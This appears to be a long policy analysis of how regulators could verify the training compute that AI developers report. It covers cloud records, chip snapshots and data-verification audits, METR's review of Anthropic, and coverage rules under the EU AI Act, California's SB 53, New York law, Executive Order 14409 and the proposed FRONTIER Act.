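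A government bound by a treaty might hide a data centre, but an American company audited under state law is much less likely to do that. The more ordinary risk is that the company has a subsidiary, a partner or a second cloud contract that the auditor doesn't know to ask about.

### Asking the cloud company

Financial auditors check a client's bank balance by writing to the bank. A compute auditor could similarly ask the cloud company for its records instead of accepting copies from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so such records exist for both developers.

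*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies already record for billing and fraud detection, including the types of chips, the hours used, how the chips are connected, and the power and network capacity they use. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such measurements without looking at the customer's code. It was right 95% of the time across ten types of model.

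That accuracy is less impressive when large training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 jobs, 20 of which are large training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would find 19 of the 20 runs but also wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. The 95% figure was also measured on customers who weren't trying to mislead anyone.

Customer checks could fill some of the gaps in billing records. Banks have to establish who their customers are and who really owns them, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a large cluster. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. The cloud company would not need to see the customer's data or code. If the warning came at half of California's threshold, the developer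 in the example would trigger it after about 73 days.

But each cloud company sees only the compute it supplies. If a developer rents from three companies, none of them has the records to calculate the total. Auditors also have no cloud company to ask when a developer owns its chips.

The United States once planned to make some of this compulsory. Besides reports from developers, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster in the example is a fifth of that size. American cloud companies would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when foreigners used their services to train large models. Because the cloud requirements were aimed at foreign developers, they would not have given regulators a second source of information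 about a Californian one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rules for the reporting. Ansari still counts the order as evidence that governments can administer compute reporting and that cloud companies can supply it. The evidence about cloud companies seems weak, since they never had to comply with a final rule.

Little of the plan remains. An older order, from January 2021, is still in force and provides for identity checks on foreign cloud customers as a defence against hacking, but it doesn't cover training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such duty, so in California an auditor needs the developer's consent to get a cloud company's records.

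### Snapshots that an inspector can trace

Invoices and logs show how long chips ran, but not which model they trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to connect the two, named after a DeepMind model. It works in five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It also records a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. If even one number in the copy changes, the hash changes completely.
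2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order used, and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching copy and the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The inspector reruns a few segments of that transcript, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. They should nearly match. They won't match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic build up over many steps.

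An auditor can then calculate the total compute from the transcript, which gives the model's size and the amount of training text. A hash that the developer can't explain may come from training it didn't report, so the method tests whether the report is complete as well as accurate, at least for chips with the logging software.

The inspector needs to look at surprisingly few chips. Take a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations at a company with 100,000 H100s. If the run lasts a year at peak speed, it uses about 4,000 of them, or 4%. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip on the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and

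1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

Inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that took part in the run. With ten million chips, the same run would use a much smaller share of them, so about 6,000 inspections a year would be needed. To detect runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. That would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 in 2021.

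These figures apply to runs that go well past the limit. A snapshot from early in a run is no evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice the chosen size. A regulator who wanted a 90% chance of catching every run above 10^26 would have to plan for 5 × 10^25, which takes roughly twice as many inspections.

Shavit presents the scheme as a design with open problems. Nobody has proved that a determined developer couldn't forge a transcript. Many existing chips lack the security features that would make the logging trustworthy. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and there is no simple way to tell this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Because the inspector would see very sensitive material, Shavit suggests doing the reruns on a small cluster that both sides trust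 and that has no outside connection.

### Proving which data trained a model

In the example, rerunning one of the 100 segments of 5,000 steps would take 21 hours on all 20,000 chips and cost about $840,000. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) looked for cheaper tests that would show which segments to rerun.

One tool prevents a developer from inventing a false data set after training. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the data set and uses it to set the model's random starting values and the order of the data. Changing one character in the data set would produce a completely different order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the declared data are almost certainly real.

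The second tool checks for memorization. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore do best on the text it was trained on most recently. A made-up checkpoint would lack this pattern. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the text, and Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. For the example's pretraining, that would cost roughly $1.1 million, plus the cost of any reruns.

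Choi and colleagues tried these tools mainly on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They then imitated a dishonest developer in several ways. The memory test detected invented checkpoints and gave a good indication when a run had skipped part of the text it was supposed to use.

Whether the developer trained on extra text matters more for a compute audit, because undeclared text means undeclared operations. The memory test can't detect extra text, since the auditor doesn't know what text to test, but rerunning a segment of the training could. The researchers added 50% more web text to one segment in one experiment, and 5% computer code in another. In both cases, the parameters changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and the auditor's rerun did not match the developer's checkpoint.

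An auditor could still miss a modest amount of extra text in a few segments. This is a serious weakness when looking for a small quantity of dangerous material, but less so when testing coverage. To pass 10^26 operations, the developer in the example would have had to train on a third more text than it declared, about 8 trillion tokens. The weakness matters only if the reported total is very close to the threshold.

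Two other limits are more troubling. The runs in these experiments took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, twelve million times fewer than 8 × 10^25. The memory effect became clearer in models with up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and nobody can fix the data's order in advance. The protocol therefore wouldn't cover a quarter of the example's compute.

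### What is ready and what needs years

Recent assessments agree fairly closely on which methods an auditor could use now. In an April 2026 study, Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

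| Method | Readiness | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now (Ansari) | Computing on the developer's own chips or at other cloud companies |
| Power measurement | Usable now for rough checks (Ansari) | Whether the chips were training AI, and how efficiently |
| Visits to data centres | Usable now (Ansari) | What happens between visits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Whether those who know will talk |
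| Sensors and traffic readers attached to existing chips | Need research and testing (Baker and colleagues) | Whether the measurements can expose a false declaration |
| Training transcripts and partial reruns | Need research (Ansari) | Forged transcripts and reinforcement learning |
| Counters in the chip that add up operations | Need research (Ansari) | Resistance to tampering |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chip counters, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres. If work had started when Ansari's study appeared, the counters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging software, and whoever controls the chip's software can tamper with them. They could still help an auditor whose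 client is cooperating.

The methods that are ready leave large margins of error when used alone. For example, an auditor might work out from a meter reading that 20,000 chips were busy for 88 days. That would mean 4.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.5 × 10^26 at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, and California's threshold lies between the two. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. Baker and colleagues expect features built into chips to eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but warn that people will probably be able to get around both these features and the external devices until there is much more research.

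Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, but add that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras doesn't need chips that report their own location.

All three assessments mainly address agreements between governments that don't trust each other and have the resources for elaborate deception. State and European laws apply to commercial developers, which Ansari treats as a separate and easier case. He thinks existing techniques could in principle deal with most of what these developers might try. A regulator auditing a company within its own borders could combine records, site visits, interviews and a few reruns today, which would give it a good check on accuracy and a fair one on completeness.

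Ansari found that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements all lacked an independent technical means of checking whether reported training compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed all relevant runs. The more recent American state laws don't create such a check either. Illinois requires audits, but its law directs the auditor to the duties on frameworks and transparency.

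### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart:

- AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly studies particular systems.
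- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential material and takes in the whole company. The material includes samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its compute.
- AAL-3 takes still less on trust.
- AAL-4 is meant to rule out any significant deception by the company, with short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware itself.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The example's audit, with its logs, checkpoints and invoices, would be around AAL-2. The auditor could find mistakes and careless omissions but could not rule out a well-organised fraud.

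They also want safeguards for the auditor's independence, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people moving between audit firms and developers would have to wait before taking certain roles. They also propose that findings expire when their assumptions stop being true. This suits a compute total well, because if the developer continues training the model in the example, the finding of 8 × 10^25 operations is out of date within days.

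### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, is a recent example of deep access. METR had to solve several of the same problems that a compute audit involves, although it did not certify any model's compute total.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees, for a total of roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores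 for unreleased models, and the training compute used in each area, all of which outsiders without this access have to guess.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with the access it had, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of that uncertainty arises because progress has no agreed unit and the estimate changes with the choice of benchmarks and comparison period. Training compute is a count of operations performed, so an auditor with similar access and a rule for what to count should get a much narrower range.

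The public has not seen most of the key evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and used that right. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material includes the analysis of what might slow further progress.

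Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell models and had seen the internal data. But other researchers can't repeat the analysis or check it for mistakes. METR also said after an earlier review for Anthropic that its methods would not yet work against a developer that tried to game them.

Redaction can matter most when a result is close to a threshold. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up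 of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The review also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

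If an auditor's best estimate of a model's compute is 9.7 × 10^25 operations, give or take 10%, the estimate is below a threshold of 10^26, but the actual figure may be above it. The auditor could keep the total secret and still publish the counting rule, the margin of error, whether the threshold falls within that margin, and the share of the developer's chip-hours that remains unexplained.

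## What the law can do when outsiders cannot measure

An auditor can check a compute total only if the developer opens its records, and a company that denies being covered has little reason to do that. The law can force the company to answer questions, put the burden of proof on it, or replace its figures with a test the government runs. The EU AI Act does all three to some extent.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation in Europe

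Suppose a provider plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A provider that has budgeted for 2 × 10^25 FLOP arguably knows this before training begins.
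2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider hasn't substantiated it well enough. Nothing in the article suspends the provider's duties in the meantime.
4. If the provider never notifies, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.
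5. After a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but not for six months and only with new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The provider bears the burden of proof in this procedure, so the Commission doesn't have to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous. But this helps only once someone has established the compute figure, because a provider that claims 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, has no presumption to rebut.

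Designation partly fills this gap because it doesn't require an exact count. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission considers: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business and other users. For compute, the Commission can use the training's estimated cost, duration or energy use instead of a count of operations.

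If the evidence can't show whether training a model took 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the Commission could still designate it based on its benchmark scores and reach. The Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models that qualify through high-impact capabilities, and the provider could challenge the decision in court.

### How the Commission can get evidence

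A public estimate of compute could start an investigation. The scientific panel may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give facts and reasons, but the Act doesn't stop it from using outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Members of the public can't issue alerts, but they can complain. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

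The AI Office can also demand information. The Act requires most providers of general-purpose models, even models below the systemic-risk threshold, to keep technical documentation that includes training compute and to hand it over on request. A provider that wrongly claims its model is below the threshold must therefore either keep a record that contradicts the claim or falsify the record. SB 53 doesn't require a company below its threshold to keep any record. The European duty doesn't cover open-source models without systemic risk either, so a developer that misclassified an open-weight model could say it had no documentation to give.

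A formal request to a provider must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, the office sent additional questions to providers with systemic-risk models. The office must therefore have sorted the providers into two groups, but the public can't see which companies are in each group.

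If a provider's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. An evaluation would reveal more about the model's capabilities than about its training compute. A cloud company's billing records would be more useful for estimating compute, but the Act's information requests go to the model's provider.

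The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of up to €60 million. At the same chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation in California is at most $100,000. The Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

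Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Without it, outsiders can't compare the Commission's classifications with their own estimates. No provider seems to have publicly contested a classification, but such a dispute could easily stay private, because the article doesn't require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments or its own reply.

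### What California and New York can demand

SB 53 has no comparable procedure and creates no public register.

California's Attorney General can probably investigate even without outside measurements, because the state's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena records on matters within their authority without first proving a violation. The difficulty is knowing which company to investigate. An employee could tell the Attorney General, although SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover the engineer who knows the compute total. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, without names.

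A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could ask registered developers for a compute total and the rule used to count it, without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires disclosure statements to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, as well as "all the information required by the office".

A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. The list could help the office decide whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, although a 45% stake doesn't prove control. The office gets this information only from companies that file.

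New York's way of funding the office may encourage companies to report one another, because registered developers share its costs. If the office cost $6 million a year and split that equally among them, three developers would pay $2 million each, while six would pay $1 million each. A registered developer would therefore save money if the office found a rival that should have registered but had not.

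New York's penalties are also heavier than California's. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court treated seven missing documents as separate violations, the maximum would be $19 million, compared with $7 million in California. The office can also impose the $1,000 daily penalty itself, after a hearing, for a missing or false statement.

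### A federal test that the public cannot see

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which bases coverage on what a model can do. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

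The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

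A government benchmark for dangerous capabilities has an advantage over self-classification, since the government runs the test and doesn't need the developer's compute records. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that such a benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, and that a mandatory system could later build on it.

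However, the public can't check the result or even read the rule. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not.

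The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

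Outsiders may also have less government evidence about AI capabilities in general. The Trump administration reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

If a developer releases a model with strong hacking skills and doesn't mention the framework, the public can't tell whether the model scored above the secret threshold. If it did, the public also can't tell whether the developer gave the government early access or declined to, as a voluntary framework allows.

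The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers that take part also have limited ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the standard is undefined. This matters more if participation isn't really optional. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

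Some of this secrecy is sensible because it stops developers from training on the benchmark's questions. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the kinds of skill it tests, the models it has designated, and a way to appeal.

### Asking the right companies for records

A regulator without a secret benchmark could combine rough public estimates with a legal demand for records. The estimates would only determine which companies to ask, so this approach could work even if the estimates were wrong fairly often.

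Take 50 AI companies that have published no safety framework, two of which should have because each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The largest model at each of the other 48 took 10^25. If outside estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the regulator's choice of cut-off has these effects:

| The regulator asks for records if the estimate exceeds | Chance of asking each covered company | Companies asked unnecessarily |
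|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 96% | About 8 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 90% | About 3 |
| 10^26 | 74% | About 1 |

With the lowest cut-off, the regulator would write to about ten companies and have a 92% chance of reaching both covered companies. Each company would have to send only its compute total, its counting rule and the main records behind them. This works only if outsiders know enough about a company to estimate its compute, so it would miss a company that trained its first large model in secret.

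Lawmakers could presume that a model is covered if a credible estimate exceeds the threshold, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer has the records, so it can settle the question far more easily than anyone else. The EU's General Court used similar reasoning when it let the Commission count all of Zalando's users because the company couldn't separate the relevant ones from the rest.

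But such a presumption would catch many honest developers near the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have a 42% chance of an estimate above 10^26. A fairer presumption would only require the developer to produce evidence in confidence, with penalties for refusing or lying. Someone would also have to decide which estimates are credible, or a rival could trigger the presumption by publishing an inflated one.

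### Signed statements, registers and alternative tests

The law could also require a company to declare that it is not covered. Once a year, a senior officer would sign a statement that none of the company's models had passed the threshold and name the counting rule used. A company that misclassifies itself under SB 53 only has to stay silent, but under this duty it would have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove and punish. American securities law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify the accounts personally since 2002, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

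Deciding who has to sign is difficult because it requires a coverage test of its own. The law could base that test on something visible, such as whether a company sells a general-purpose model it trained itself. Many small companies would then sign a form that plainly didn't concern them, but a one-page form is a small burden. The test would still miss companies that train models only for internal use.

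If New York's public register also listed companies that had declared themselves not covered, outsiders could compare each declaration with their own estimates and see which companies had filed nothing.

Lawmakers can also change how tests combine. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a regulator has to prove both. Suppose that, among companies that exceed both, outsiders can prove the compute part for 50% and the revenue part for 90%. If the two are independent, outsiders could prove that 45% of these companies are covered by a law that requires both thresholds, or 95% if the law requires either one.

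Coverage would be much easier to verify if a law required only one of the tests, but each test would then have to be a sensible reason for coverage by itself. Revenue is not, because a revenue test alone would also cover supermarkets. Spending on AI would be a better test. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A law could cover developers that meet either a spending test like this or a compute threshold.

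All of these designs still need a rule for counting operations. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common approach in which a statute contains the basic definition and an agency issues and updates a more detailed one. For instance, the legislature could set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let an agency decide how to count those used for synthetic data and distillation.

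### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps California's compute threshold but adds a spending test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A developer counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

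The revenue threshold is much lower than California's, and developers recalculate their revenue every month. If a frontier developer with enough spending started to earn $10 million a month in January 2027, it would count as large from 1 July. Under California's SB 53, it would not count as large even in 2028, because $120 million a year is below the $500 million threshold. But a company with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, would still not count as large however much it spent.

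Outsiders would find the spending test hard to check for a company that spends close to $1 billion. The test covers money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, which ordinary accounts don't separate out, though it makes no difference whether the company records that money as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. The definition of an affiliate could also cause disputes. Read literally, it covers only companies that control one another through an intermediary, and leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

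The bill's penalties would give companies a stronger reason not to stay silent. A frontier developer of any size could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules, or up to $365 million for a year's silence. If the chance of paying that maximum were 10%, the expected cost would be $36.5 million. Large developers would also have to register or face a penalty of $10,000 a day, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of those registered. As in New York, the registration form would not have to include a compute total.

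Under the bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If dangerous models came to need less compute, only Congress could lower the thresholds. States would have little room to respond, because the bill would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

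### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The next day, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

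Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the bill for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and making the government seek a court order to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to revise the part on state laws.

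Sacks is right that a start-up could pass the lower threshold. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and would take 2,000 of these chips about five months. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as they forecast above 10^26.

Sacks's warning about "most of Silicon Valley" still seems exaggerated, because most start-ups build on other companies' models instead of training their own from scratch. It would be more plausible if a law counted the compute used to train an open-weight model towards the total of every company that fine-tuned it, as Curl thinks SB 53 may.

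The argument for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a capable model needs. The Reason Foundation says algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests recent progress has been faster.

A lower threshold also affects which companies outsiders can classify. The table again assumes that estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction.

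| Outside estimate | Rough cost of the run | Chance of being above 10^26 | Chance of being above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | $420 million | 84% | Over 99% |
| 7.3 × 10^25 | $100 million | 39% | 96% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 2% | 50% |
| 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | Under 1% | 26% |

The lower threshold would remove most of the doubt about the leading companies. For example, it would probably cover nearly all of Anthropic's larger 2026 models, whereas outsiders can't tell which of them passed 10^26.

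Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make smaller developers the doubtful cases. With a threshold of 10^26, an outsider can't be 95% sure whether a model is above or below it if the estimate is between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.1 × 10^26. Models in that range cost between $23 million and $850 million to train. With a threshold of 10^25, the uncertain range is $2.3 million to $85 million. Many more companies can afford training runs of that size, and journalists and researchers pay less attention to them, so the estimates would probably be worse too.

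Lawmakers could reduce this problem by combining the lower compute threshold with a spending test like the FRONTIER Act's. Outsiders could usually tell, without access to its accounts, that a start-up that had spent $50 million in three years was far below $1 billion. The leading developers have spent far more than $1 billion. Only companies near that figure would be hard to classify, and there are probably few of them now. The drawback is that the law would exempt a developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

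### California's review

California has to consider these questions by 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no report filed yet, and no draft seems to be public.

The California Department of Technology asked academics, companies, the open-source community and others for comments, but agreed to review only those it received before 1 June 2026. It said it might publish them with the submitters' names, but it does not appear to have done so. The deadline passed the day before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Anthropic's draft leaked and Anthropic made its disclosure about its training compute. Commenters could not address these developments, but the department can still consider them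 because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence.

The department must also take federal thresholds into account and align its definitions with any in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, so there is no federal statute to follow yet. The executive order's threshold is classified, so California can't adopt it and also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

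Under this section of the law, the department makes recommendations only about the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could recommend a counting rule, a different threshold, or a presumption that a model is covered unless its developer shows otherwise, since each can be part of a definition. A public register or a yearly signed statement would be a new duty, which the legislature would have to add separately.
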